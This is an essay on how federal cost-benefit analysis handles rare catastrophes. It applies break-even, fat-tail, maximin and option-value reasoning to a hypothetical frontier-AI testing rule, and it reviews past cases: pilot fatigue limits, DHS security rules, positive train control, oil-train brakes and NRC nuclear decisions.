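An analyst first multiplies the reduction in the probability of a disaster under a rule by the loss the disaster would cause. Suppose a chemical plant has a 3 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people, and a better valve would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000. The valve lowers the chance by 2 in 1,000, so it prevents an average of 0.1 deaths a year.

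To compare this with the price of the valve, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to a reduction in risk that prevents one expected death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. At that value, the valve is worth $1.3 million a year, plus any property damage it prevents.

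Analysts then discount later costs and benefits, on the ground that people could invest money today and have more of it later. A $13 million benefit 50 years from now counts as about $3 million today at a discount rate of 3%, and about $440,000 at 7%. The whole calculation is

$$\text{net benefit} = \sum_t \frac{\Delta p_t \,(N V + D) - C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $\Delta p_t$ is the probability that the rule removes in year $t$, $N$ the number of deaths, $V$ the value of a statistical life, $D$ the other damage, $C_t$ the rule's cost that year and $r$ the discount rate.

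The cost should include forgone innovation as well as what developers spend. If the new models released each year added $240 billion a year to economic output, a rule that delayed every new model by 30 days would cost about $20 billion a year, far more than the tests themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favors light regulation, wants agencies to estimate such effects for every AI rule, including effects on competition and on the country's technological position. That is reasonable, but the $240 billion is a guess about products that don't exist yet. An analyst who includes a guess for lost innovation but omits any estimate for a catastrophe is holding the two to different standards of evidence.

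### Where a catastrophe drops out

An analyst who has no accepted value for $\Delta p_t$ cannot calculate the benefit, however large $N$ is. In practice, the analyst usually describes the catastrophe in words and adds up the effects that have numbers.

A long record of past events can also mislead. Suppose a disaster that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, valued at $1.3 billion. But the chance of seeing no such disaster in 50 years is $0.999^{50}$, or 95%, so an analyst who relied on a 50-year record would most likely estimate the toll at zero. The record for frontier AI is much shorter and comes from models less capable than the ones the rule would cover.

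Even when an analysis describes a catastrophe well, the description may not affect the rule's calculated net benefit. If a rule costs $500 million a year and its benefits are described only in words, the summary table will show a net loss of $500 million a year. Officials and opponents can quote that number without reading the text that qualifies it.

Officially, OIRA does not allow this. Clark says one purpose of the analysis is to learn whether the quantified and unquantified benefits together are likely to justify the costs. He also asks agencies to show that a rule corrects a market failure. A rule on frontier AI would probably meet that requirement, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and so has too little reason to prevent one. But Clark warns in a footnote that if an agency finds no market failure and still reports a net benefit, it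 may have missed some costs. He does not warn there that an agency reporting a net loss may have missed some benefits.

### OMB's instructions to analysts

OMB explains how agencies should do these analyses in Circular A-4, which it first issued in September 2003 and revised on November 9, 2023. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to ordinary final rules from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). An archived page from the Biden White House's *Regulatory Matters* lists the 2003 text as "superseded and rescinded". On January 31, 2025, President Trump's ten-for-one order directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

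Clark's April 2025 guidance follows the 2003 text on discount rates and uncertainty. In January 2026, Hubbell and Krupnick's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* still treated the 2003 text as OMB's current guidance, and OMB does not appear to have replaced it since.

| | 2003 text, now in force | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Main discount rates | 3% and 7% | 2% |
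| Effects on future generations | A lower rate as an additional check | Rates that decline over time |
| Attitude to risk | Neutral, unless the agency justifies another | Agencies may give extra weight to avoiding very bad outcomes |
| Catastrophic risk | No separate instruction | A footnote in the draft on costs to future generations |
| Benefits without a price | Description and break-even analysis | Much the same |

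The 2003 text is risk-neutral, so a sure loss of 100 lives counts the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. Many people would pay more to avoid the second, because a society can recover more easily from losing 100 people than from losing 100,000. The revision gave agencies more room to reflect this preference.

In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) of the Institute for Law & AI wanted the draft revision to go further. They pointed out that it asked analysts to cover the important effects "likely to result from regulation". An analyst could read "likely" to exclude a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance, so they asked OMB to say that very improbable catastrophes count. They also asked for a minimum time horizon, better guidance on choosing between models, and a discount rate of zero for some irreversible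 harms. Viscusi, an economist on OMB's peer review panel, mostly proposed different changes.

Their example of the UK Treasury's discount rate weakens their argument. They praise the Treasury for including the chance of a devastating event in the rate, which they regard as a form of caution about risk. But including it raises the rate, because future benefits are worth less if people may not survive to enjoy them, and a higher rate makes long-term safeguards look less valuable.

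For frontier AI, the choice between the two versions matters less than the estimated probability of a catastrophe. A benefit 50 years away is worth 11 times as much at the revision's 2% discount rate as at 7%, but for a benefit ten years away, which is more relevant to AI, the ratio is only 1.6. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither version specifies which estimate to use.

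The 2003 text requires a formal, quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* argued at the time that this would be expensive and delay health and safety rules. It could be hard to tell whether the requirement applied to the AI testing rule, because the rule's costs might be well below $1 billion and people disagree about the size of its benefits.

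### Deaths from air pollution

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. These benefits had had an accepted value for decades, so the decision helps show what happens to a benefit in a federal analysis when it no longer has a dollar value.

The EPA announced the change in its analysis of a rule on pollution from new combustion turbines, most of which generate electricity from natural gas. EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" and said it would report only emissions until it had enough confidence in its models. For the proposed rule, the agency had published a *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024). It called the 2026 document an "economic impact analysis", which, as Hubbell and Krupnick explain, normally leaves out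 benefits and their comparison with costs.

The turbine rule tightens the limit on nitrogen oxides for some turbines and loosens it for a large, efficient type. Nitrogen oxides help form fine particles and ozone. The EPA did not know how many of the efficient turbines companies would build, so it calculated a low case and a high case with twice as many. The totals below are sums of its yearly figures.

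| | Net savings, at 3% | Change in nitrogen oxides, 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Low case | $33.8 million | 765 tons less |
| High case | $87.0 million | 220 tons more |

The high case produces more pollution, but it looks $53 million better because the EPA put a dollar value only on the savings. The EPA also counted fuel savings over the turbines' full 30-year lives, but emissions only to 2032. These amounts of pollution are small, and pricing them might not have changed the decision. But the EPA described the health effects in words over several pages, and they had no effect on its conclusion that the rule saves money.

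The EPA has a point about uncertainty. It used to multiply tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also argues that pollution's effects are less certain where the air already meets federal standards. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had addressed such doubts for decades by publishing ranges and alternative estimates, and that expert panels had repeatedly found that fine particles cause early death. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits. Hubbell led the team that built the agency's software for these estimates, so he is partly defending his own work. Even so, analysts usually give an uncertain benefit a wide range, and leaving it out of the total treats it as zero.

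The EPA was also much less demanding about costs. Hubbell and Krupnick count six lines on cost uncertainty in the turbine analysis. Their count is slightly unfair, because the EPA discusses gaps in its turbine data elsewhere in the document, but the agency still gave costs to three significant figures.

The EPA replied that declining to put a dollar value on health does not mean ignoring it (ABC News, 2026). Officials may well consider health, but outsiders can no longer check how much weight they give it. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* similarly argues that without counting the health effects, nobody can tell whether pollution controls are worth their cost.

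The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports, citing an internal email, that the change will apply to every proposal from the EPA's air office, not just those on turbines. These include the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. In October 2026, the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which covers oil and gas wells, gave the projected economic gains in dollars and listed the projected increases in emissions in a separate table. The separate table does not prove that the EPA left every health effect without a dollar value, but Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that agencies now seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are repealing.

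The EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the early deaths avoided by reducing fine particles because it considered the estimates too uncertain. This shows how much certainty an administration can demand before it counts a benefit. The link between fine particles and early death has far more data behind it than any forecast of an AI-assisted biological attack, so an office that applied the same standard would almost certainly refuse to put a dollar value on preventing such an attack. The EPA made this change itself, so it is not evidence that OIRA weakens rules.

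### How small a probability would justify the rule

Break-even analysis gets around the missing probability. Instead of estimating how much risk a rule removes, the analyst calculates how much it would have to remove for its benefits to equal its costs. Counting only deaths, that is

$$\Delta p^* = \frac{C}{N V}$$

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the testing rule costs $500 million a year, which is probably high for a rule that covers so few companies, and a statistical life is worth $13 million. If the disaster would kill 100,000 people, the loss is $1.3 trillion, and the rule pays for itself if it cuts the annual probability by

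$$\frac{\$500 \text{ million}}{100{,}000 \times \$13 \text{ million}} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}600}$$

If the disaster would kill 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, cutting its probability by about 1 in 9 million would be enough.

The loss in the second case comes to $4,420 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the country. The calculation can still make sense because nobody has to pay that sum. The rule costs each American about $1.47 a year and lowers their risk of death by 1 in 9 million. If people would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they should also be willing to pay $1.47 to avoid this smaller one.

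The rule has to remove that much risk, so the underlying risk must be larger unless testing works perfectly. The table shows how large.

| Share of the risk that testing removes | Annual risk needed if 100,000 people would die | Annual risk needed if 340 million would die |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 8.8 million |
| 10% | 1 in 260 | 1 in 880,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 26 | 1 in 88,000 |

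Forgone innovation also increases the risk reduction needed to justify the rule. At the invented figure of $20 billion a year used above, the rule would have to remove a risk of about 1 in 63 for the smaller disaster and 1 in 216,000 for the larger one. Few people would believe the first figure, so an analyst who expected a disaster of that size should look for a rule without the 30-day hold. For the larger disaster, the required reduction is still small.

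The rule may therefore still pass a cost-benefit test. If the worst case is very large, a reviewer who rejects the rule because it costs too much is in effect claiming that it lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by less than 1 in 9 million, or less than 1 in 216,000 if innovation losses are counted. That is a confident claim about a probability the reviewer says nobody can know. The reviewer can avoid making it only by refusing to consider any probability, and the dispute is then over whether to accept one.

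The reluctance is reasonable because the same arithmetic would justify a $500 million-a-year rule against anything that can be linked to human extinction, however weakly. A hundred such rules would cost $50 billion a year, and no test could show whether any of them had removed a risk of 1 in 9 million. Cass Sunstein, the former head of OIRA, defends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), but he thinks it works best when an agency can put some bounds on the benefit or compare it with something better known. Otherwise the agency has calculated how much a rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost, but has given no reason to think the rule would reduce it that much.

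The Commerce Department could supply some bounds by breaking the risk into parts. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious attempt at a biological attack at 1 in 50 a year, the chance that an AI model's help turns a failure into a success at 1 in 20, and the chance that testing prevents this at 1 in 4. The rule would then remove an annual risk of 1 in 4,000. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, removing that risk is worth $325 million a year, so a $500 million rule would narrowly fail. These numbers are invented too, but a reviewer could dispute each one, and laboratory studies of how much models help novices would help estimate the second.

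OIRA's parent office, OMB, has used expert judgment in this way before. Hubbell and Krupnick report that in the 2000s OMB and the EPA together asked experts how strongly fine particles affect death rates, and that dozens of later analyses used the answers. Those experts had large studies of real deaths. Experts on AI catastrophe would have to rely much more on theory, and their answers would probably differ much more.

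### Fat tails

The break-even example used one size of disaster at a time. Disasters come in many sizes, and the expected loss depends on how quickly their probability falls as they get larger. In the table below, a disaster ten times worse is one-hundredth as likely if the distribution has a thin tail and half as likely if it has a fat one.

| Deaths | Thin tail: annual chance | Expected deaths | Fat tail: annual chance | Expected deaths |
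|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 in 800 | 1,250 |

An analyst can ignore the largest disasters with almost no effect on the estimate if the tail is thin, but they account for most of the expected deaths if it is fat. A short record is likely to contain only the smallest disaster, and both distributions assign that the same probability, so it is hard to tell from the record which distribution is right.

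In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from a possible catastrophe can be infinite. He assumed that scientists have too little data to be sure how widely outcomes can vary, so the probability they assign to extreme outcomes falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse (a "fat tail"). He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people get closer to having nothing. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the catastrophe, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the worst loss, but the answer then depends mainly on the cap.

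William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the probability distribution has a fat enough tail and people are averse enough to ruin. He saw no good evidence that climate change met both conditions. A society that took the theorem literally would also spend almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of extinction, and no society behaves that way. Nordhaus added that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

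Nordhaus seems right about the infinite expected loss, which doesn't arise in ordinary regulatory analysis anyway. Deaths cannot exceed the population, so with a fixed value per statistical life the loss is very large but finite. Weitzman's more modest point still holds. An analyst who leaves out the worst cases because they are improbable may leave out most of the expected harm. Changing course may also be harder with AI than with the climate. Winter and colleagues note that a developer who publishes a powerful model's weights may be unable to undo the release.

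### Maximin and the costs of precaution

When nobody can estimate a probability, one response is to use a decision rule that doesn't need one, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People who want strict limits on new technologies often reason roughly this way.

Applied strictly, maximin ranks a testing rule slightly below doing nothing. The worst outcome is a catastrophe either way, because a dangerous model might pass the test, and with the rule the country would also have paid for testing. Maximin compares only worst outcomes, so it doesn't account for how much the rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe. It could favor only a measure that rules out the catastrophe altogether, such as a ban that nobody could evade.

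A ban on advanced AI also has a worst case, such as a country failing to develop a vaccine in time for the next deadly pandemic. Sunstein makes a more general form of this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If officials must avoid any action that might cause grave harm, they may neither regulate nor leave things alone, since both could cause such harm. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people think of one danger and forget the others.

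This objection defeats precaution as an absolute rule, but a particular safeguard can still be justified because the harms on the two sides can differ in size. The hypothetical $20 billion a year in forgone innovation is worth about 1,540 statistical lives, a serious loss if the delay holds up new medicines. To offset that loss, the rule would have to lower the annual probability of a disaster that killed 100,000 people by about 1.5 percentage points, or of one that killed 340 million by about 1 in 220,000. A large enough catastrophe could also leave nobody to recover, while a delayed medicine still helps patients after it arrives.

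In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argues that maximin is generally a very bad guide to regulation, but that it can make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities at all. He is much less sure when avoiding that outcome means giving up very large gains, and he warns that a new technology may also offer a small chance of something extraordinarily good. Frontier AI is a clear example of this difficulty. His argument supports an inexpensive testing rule much better than a ban, but that conclusion depends on weighing costs and probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

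### What ordinary analysis says governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more than they do on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They use standard cost-benefit analysis and count only people who are alive now, so their argument doesn't depend on caring a great deal about people in the distant future. They also think this is a better basis for public policy than concern for the far future, which could demand extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept.

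The method fits the 2003 Circular A-4 fairly well because it needs no special discount rate and no value for future generations. It does need probabilities, which for AI come from the judgments of researchers and forecasters. A reviewer who accepts those judgments will find the conclusion hard to avoid, but one who rejects them can value the benefit at zero while agreeing with every other step.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar result for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He compares AI risk with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to counter a roughly 0.3% risk of death. At $13 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $130,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. His model suggests that spending at least 1% of national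 output a year on reducing AI risk can be justified without counting future generations. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that would be $300 billion a year, or 600 times the cost of the illustrative testing rule.

Jones's result depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, the right amount to spend is close to zero, however large the risk is. During the pandemic, officials could watch death rates respond within weeks, but nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe. His figure therefore supports a wide search for safeguards more strongly than it supports any particular rule. A reviewer could accept it and still ask the Commerce Department to show that its test can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

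### The value of waiting

ICLE makes a more practical case against early rules in its comments to the White House science office. It argues that nobody yet knows how AI will develop, so rules written now will probably ban some useful things and miss some harmful ones. If regulators apply existing laws and gather evidence first, they can write better rules later. Waiting keeps the choice of rules open, a benefit economists call option value.

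A simple example shows when this works. Suppose there is an even chance that a risk is real. If it is, the testing rule removes a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of 100,000 deaths, worth $1.3 billion a year, and if it isn't, the rule does nothing. The rule costs $500 million a year to run, plus a one-time setup cost $S$ that nobody can recover. Suppose also that everyone will know in a year whether the risk is real. Starting now gives an expected net gain in the first year, before setup, of

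$$0.5 \times \$1.3 \text{ billion} - \$0.5 \text{ billion} = \$150 \text{ million}$$

By waiting, the government gives up that $150 million but saves half of the setup cost, $S$, on average, because half the time it learns that it never needed the rule. Waiting is therefore better if $S$ is more than $300 million, ignoring discounting. If $S$ is zero, starting now is better, since the government can repeal the rule after a year. For a disaster that would kill 340 million people, waiting would be better only if $S$ exceeded about $4.4 trillion.

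The example favors waiting because it assumes that a year without the rule will reveal the truth. That is plausible for common harms such as biased hiring software, where thousands of decisions leave a record. A rare catastrophe may leave no evidence until it happens. The Center for Effective Government made this objection to earlier demands for certainty about global warming, arguing that the only way to be sure of the specific damage is to wait and see. A testing rule would also produce some of the evidence that ICLE wants regulators to collect. ICLE's argument is stronger against fixed technical requirements, which can stay in force long after the technology has changed.

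Irreversibility can be a reason for or against a precautionary rule. Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it can be worth paying extra now to keep a society from permanently losing options. But companies also cannot recover money spent on complying with a bad rule, which is the loss ICLE has in mind. In the example, this sunk cost is $S$, and it determines the result only when the possible catastrophe is fairly small.

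ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft until the industry had more experience, unless a serious incident occurred. ICLE credits this policy with helping a thriving industry develop. But passengers had to receive written warnings and give informed consent, and ICLE notes that the agency could still license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public. The government delayed regulating only the risks that passengers had agreed to take. An AI-assisted biological attack would mostly kill people who had never agreed to the risk, so the precedent supports a testing rule at least as well as it supports waiting.

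The moratorium also shows how hard it is to end a waiting period. It was originally set to expire in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028.

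## What happened to earlier rules against rare disasters

Federal agencies have written rules to prevent plane crashes, bombings, train collisions and nuclear accidents, and the results have varied. Some rules went ahead with no estimate of the harm they would prevent, while one with detailed estimates lost part of its coverage during OIRA's review.

### Tired pilots

In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York. The crash killed 50 people and drew attention to how little some regional pilots slept. Congress then ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to limit pilots' hours based on the best available science. The FAA's September 2010 proposal covered both passenger and cargo pilots, because the agency considered the causes of fatigue to be the same for all pilots. The final rule of January 2012 exempted cargo airlines, though they could choose to follow it.

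According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the FAA's draft had rejected the cargo airlines' request for an exemption, and a marked-up copy shows that the exemption was added during OIRA's 125-day review. Aviation Week's *FAA Wanted Flight-Duty Time Rule To Cover Cargo Carriers* reports that the FAA had wanted to cover cargo pilots because night flying put them at "higher risk", and that OMB recommended deleting the passages that made this argument. Industry representatives met OIRA at least six times, and supporters of a stronger rule, including relatives of the Colgan victims, had at least five meetings, so unequal access does not explain the exemption very well.

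The estimates below come from the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) and a 2014 correction with the same title.

| | Estimated cost | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger flights, 2012 | $390 million | $376 million to $716 million |
| Cargo flights, 2012 | $306 million | $20 million to $33 million for one fatal crash avoided |
| Cargo flights, corrected in 2014 | $452 million | $3 million to $10 million |

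The FAA's lower estimate of the benefits for passenger flights fell $14 million short of the cost, but the agency argued that benefits it had not quantified covered the gap. It could not plausibly argue the same for cargo. Each cargo crash would kill only a few crew members, so on the 2012 figures the rule would have had to prevent between 9 and 15 fatal crashes in ten years to justify its cost. The FAA had concluded that the 16-hour shifts allowed under the old rules were "almost always unsafe for passenger operations", but cargo pilots are still permitted to work them.

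The FAA published a cost-benefit analysis with its proposal, so the Center for Progressive Reform seems wrong to suggest that the agency first did one during OIRA's review. But the final analysis is dated November 18, 2011, three months into the review, so it is reasonable to suspect that the FAA rewrote it to support the exemption. The FAA later found errors in the cargo costs while preparing to defend the rule in court, and correcting them strengthened the case for the exemption.

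The cargo estimate was sensitive to deaths on the ground. At $6 million per statistical life, a figure another department was using in 2011, preventing one crash that killed about 75 people on the ground would have covered even the rule's corrected cost. Such a crash is much rarer than one that kills only the crew. The cargo airlines also argued that the rule would not have affected seven of eight past cargo accidents.

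Cargo pilots sued, arguing that Congress had told the FAA to follow the science and had not mentioned costs. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), because Congress had also let the FAA consider any other matters it thought appropriate, and the court found it reasonable to include costs among them. The court was deferring to the agency's reading of the law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024, so judges would now have to interpret the law themselves. The exemption was still in force in February 2026, when two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the *Safe Skies Act of 2026* to end it.

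This is one of the best-documented cases of a rule being weakened during OIRA review. It does not support the claim that rules fail because their benefits are hard to quantify, since the FAA had quantified the benefits for cargo flights and found them to be small.

### Security rules after the 2001 attacks

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied on break-even analysis because nobody could estimate how often terrorists would attack or how many attacks a given rule would stop.

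Its proposed rule on ammonium nitrate is a good example. The chemical is a common fertilizer, and it was the main explosive in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Congress ordered DHS to regulate its sale. In August 2011, the department proposed that every buyer and seller register and undergo a check against a terrorist watch list. DHS (2011) valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each, added property damage and other direct costs, and put the loss from such an attack at $1.35 billion. The rule would cost $95.5 million a year, so it would break even if it prevented one such attack every

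$$\frac{\$1.35 \text{ billion}}{\$95.5 \text{ million}} \approx 14.1 \text{ years}$$

The United States had suffered one ammonium nitrate attack on that scale in the previous 16 years. At that rate, a rule that stopped every attack would have prevented losses of only about $84 million a year, slightly less than the rule would have cost. DHS could reasonably reply that one event is too few to establish a rate, and that its figure left out wider effects such as public fear. OMB reviewed the proposal and let DHS publish it.

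DHS never finished the rule. CISA, the DHS agency now responsible for the program, still describes it as proposed on its page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, which lists no step after a comment period that ended in September 2019. The public record does not explain why DHS didn't finish the rule. It would have covered between 65,000 and 106,000 farms and other businesses, so many people had a reason to oppose it. DHS also spent years studying which chemicals and mixtures to control.

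Two costlier security rules did take effect. In 2008 DHS and the State Department required travelers from Canada, Mexico and Bermuda, and Americans returning from those countries, to show passports or similar documents at land and sea crossings. GAO's *Documents Required for Travelers Departing From or Arriving in the United States* (2008) gives the total cost over 14 years as $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion. The departments could not readily quantify the security benefits, so they used break-even analysis. They also estimated that shorter waits at the border might be worth $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion. If so, the time savings would have roughly covered the rule's cost even if it stopped no terrorists.

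The other rule covered the body scanners that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses at airports. According to GAO's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the scanners cost about $2.1 billion from 2008 to 2017. They would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. TSA began using scanners in 2008 but proposed a rule only after a 2011 court order. OMB could review the rule, but TSA had already recorded two-thirds of the ten-year cost by the end of 2014. The Mercatus Center, a research center that often criticizes regulation, gave the 2013 proposal 11 points out of 30, and one out of five for evidence that TSA had used its analysis to make decisions.

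These break-even figures depend heavily on the assumed threat. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis* (Willis and LaTourrette, 2008) studied the border rule with a risk model from the insurance industry. The model estimated expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, so the rule had to reduce them by 7% to 13% to justify its cost. The required reduction rose to 14% to 26% if the true threat was half as large, and fell to 3.5% to 6.6% if it was twice as large. The model could not establish whether checking passports reduces terrorism by 3% or by 30%.

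Attackers can also adapt. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) points out that a terrorist who cannot buy the chemicals for a bomb may use a vehicle, a gun or a knife instead. A rule that prevents one Oklahoma City bombing may therefore save fewer than 168 lives. The same problem would affect the Commerce Department's AI testing rule, because an attacker who could not get help from a tested model might download an untested one from another country.

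The federal government seems to have been fairly tolerant of these gaps. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) describes security rules as largely exempt from the analysis that is routine for transportation and environmental rules. According to *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, DHS issued 13 economically significant rules in its first five years, at a cost of at least $4 billion a year, and most of the analyses were seriously incomplete. The Cato Institute argues that counterterrorism officials are exceptionally risk-averse and fear the reaction if they relax a measure that isn't worth its cost.

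This suggests that rules against hard-to-quantify risks don't always do badly in central review. When voters and the President fear a danger, the lack of an estimate of its probability may even help a rule, because nobody can show that the rule costs too much.

### Trains that stop themselves

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the engineer goes too fast or passes a red signal. Congress required it on many rail lines in October 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

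The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the positive train control rule's costs over 20 years would be about 20 times its benefits, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010).

| Discount rate | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $13.2 billion | $674 million |
| 7% | $9.5 billion | $440 million |

OMB reviewed the train control rule, and the agency issued it in January 2010, noting that nearly all of the costs came from the law itself. Few major rules have estimated costs that clearly exceed their benefits. Among 39 major rules with large costs or benefits, the Congressional Research Service (2011) found only one whose lowest estimated cost exceeded its highest estimated benefit. The agency that issued it blamed the lack of discretion in its statute, a description that fits the train control rule.

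The agency relaxed the rule where it had discretion. In 2012, it dropped some requirements for lines that do not carry chemicals toxic to inhale. GAO's *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2012) covers this amendment, which the agency expected to save $620 million to $818 million over 20 years, or about 6% of the original cost. The main requirement stayed in place because only Congress could remove it.

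Railroads were supposed to finish installing positive train control by the end of 2015, but the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* explains that Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that qualified. They finished in December 2020, 12 years after the law passed. OIRA did not cause this delay, which was much longer than a typical OIRA review.

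It is hard to say whether the mandate was a mistake, because the answer depends on which benefits analysts count. The Mercatus Center criticizes Congress for almost ignoring an earlier federal study that found that costs far exceeded safety benefits. If that study was right, the money could have saved many more lives elsewhere, and a reviewer with the power to block the rule would have been right to do so. But Resor, Smith and Patel, in *Positive Train Control*, describe an estimate of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion in benefits every year, several times the total the railroad agency expected over 20 years. In *Positive Train Control* (2013), GAO accepts that costs exceed the safety benefits but sees possible business benefits for the railroads. Railroads would presumably have installed the system without a mandate if they had expected returns as large as the higher estimate implies.

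### Brakes for oil trains

In July 2013 an unattended oil train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and exploded, killing 47 people. The U.S. Transportation Department responded in May 2015 with a rule that required electronic brakes on some long trains carrying flammable liquids. These brakes act on every car at once, while ordinary air brakes take several seconds to engage at the back of the train. The department estimated that the electronic brakes would cost up to $664 million over 20 years and prevent between $470 million and $1.1 billion in damage.

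That December, Congress told the department to test the brakes, redo its analysis and repeal the requirement if the costs exceeded the benefits. Under a new administration, the department cut its estimate of benefits to between $131 million and $374 million, partly because railroads were carrying less oil. It repealed the requirement in September 2018.

Three months later, the Associated Press found that the new analysis had left out a common type of derailment, in which burning oil destroys property but does not kill many people. Counting those accidents would have raised the estimated benefits by $48 million to $117 million. The department admitted the error but said that costs still exceeded benefits in every scenario.

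The lower estimate may well have been closer to the truth, since traffic had fallen. But a change in assumptions cut the top estimate by about two-thirds, and Congress had made the rule's survival depend on that estimate. A requirement to compare costs and benefits gives a lot of power to whoever is in office when the comparison is made. The estimated benefits of an AI rule could change at least as much after an election, because analysts would have much less data to constrain their estimates.

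### Nuclear power without an outside reviewer

OIRA did not review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until 2025, so the NRC's earlier decisions show what can happen when an agency applies a cost-benefit test to its own decisions. Under its "backfit" rule, the NRC generally orders changes to existing plants only if they would make the public substantially safer and the improvement justifies the cost. It ignores cost when a plant needs a change to provide adequate protection.

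In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Operators struggled to release pressure from the containment structures, the steel and concrete shells that hold radioactive material in. Thirty-one American reactors had similar containments. In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended installing filtered vents at these reactors, so that operators could release pressure while the filters trapped most of the radioactive material.

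The staff's models made a meltdown very unlikely, so their numbers did not justify the filters. The staff argued instead from "defense in depth", the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection in case engineers have misjudged one of them. This is a sensible response to unknown probabilities, because a model cannot include a failure nobody has thought of. But the principle does not specify how many layers are enough, so a commissioner who doubts that another layer is needed can always reject it.

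In March 2013, the commissioners ordered stronger vents that would work during a meltdown and told the staff to study filters further. They ended that work in August 2015 without requiring filters. This compromise made plants safer than before, but less safe than the staff had wanted.

The second case concerns used nuclear fuel, which plants keep in deep pools of water. If a pool drained, the fuel could overheat and burn. Moving older fuel into dry steel and concrete casks would leave less in the pool to catch fire. The NRC's staff concluded in 2013 that the benefits of moving it early did not justify the cost, and in 2014 the commissioners decided not to require the move.

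Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel criticized this analysis in the journal *Science* in 2017. They objected that the NRC had left out terrorist attacks and any damage more than 50 miles from the plant. On their estimate, a fire at one crowded pool could force about 8 million people to move and cause $2 trillion in damage. Moving the fuel would cost roughly $50 million per plant. Taking both figures as given, the transfer would break even if it reduced the chance of such a fire by

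$$\frac{\$50 \text{ million}}{\$2 \text{ trillion}} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

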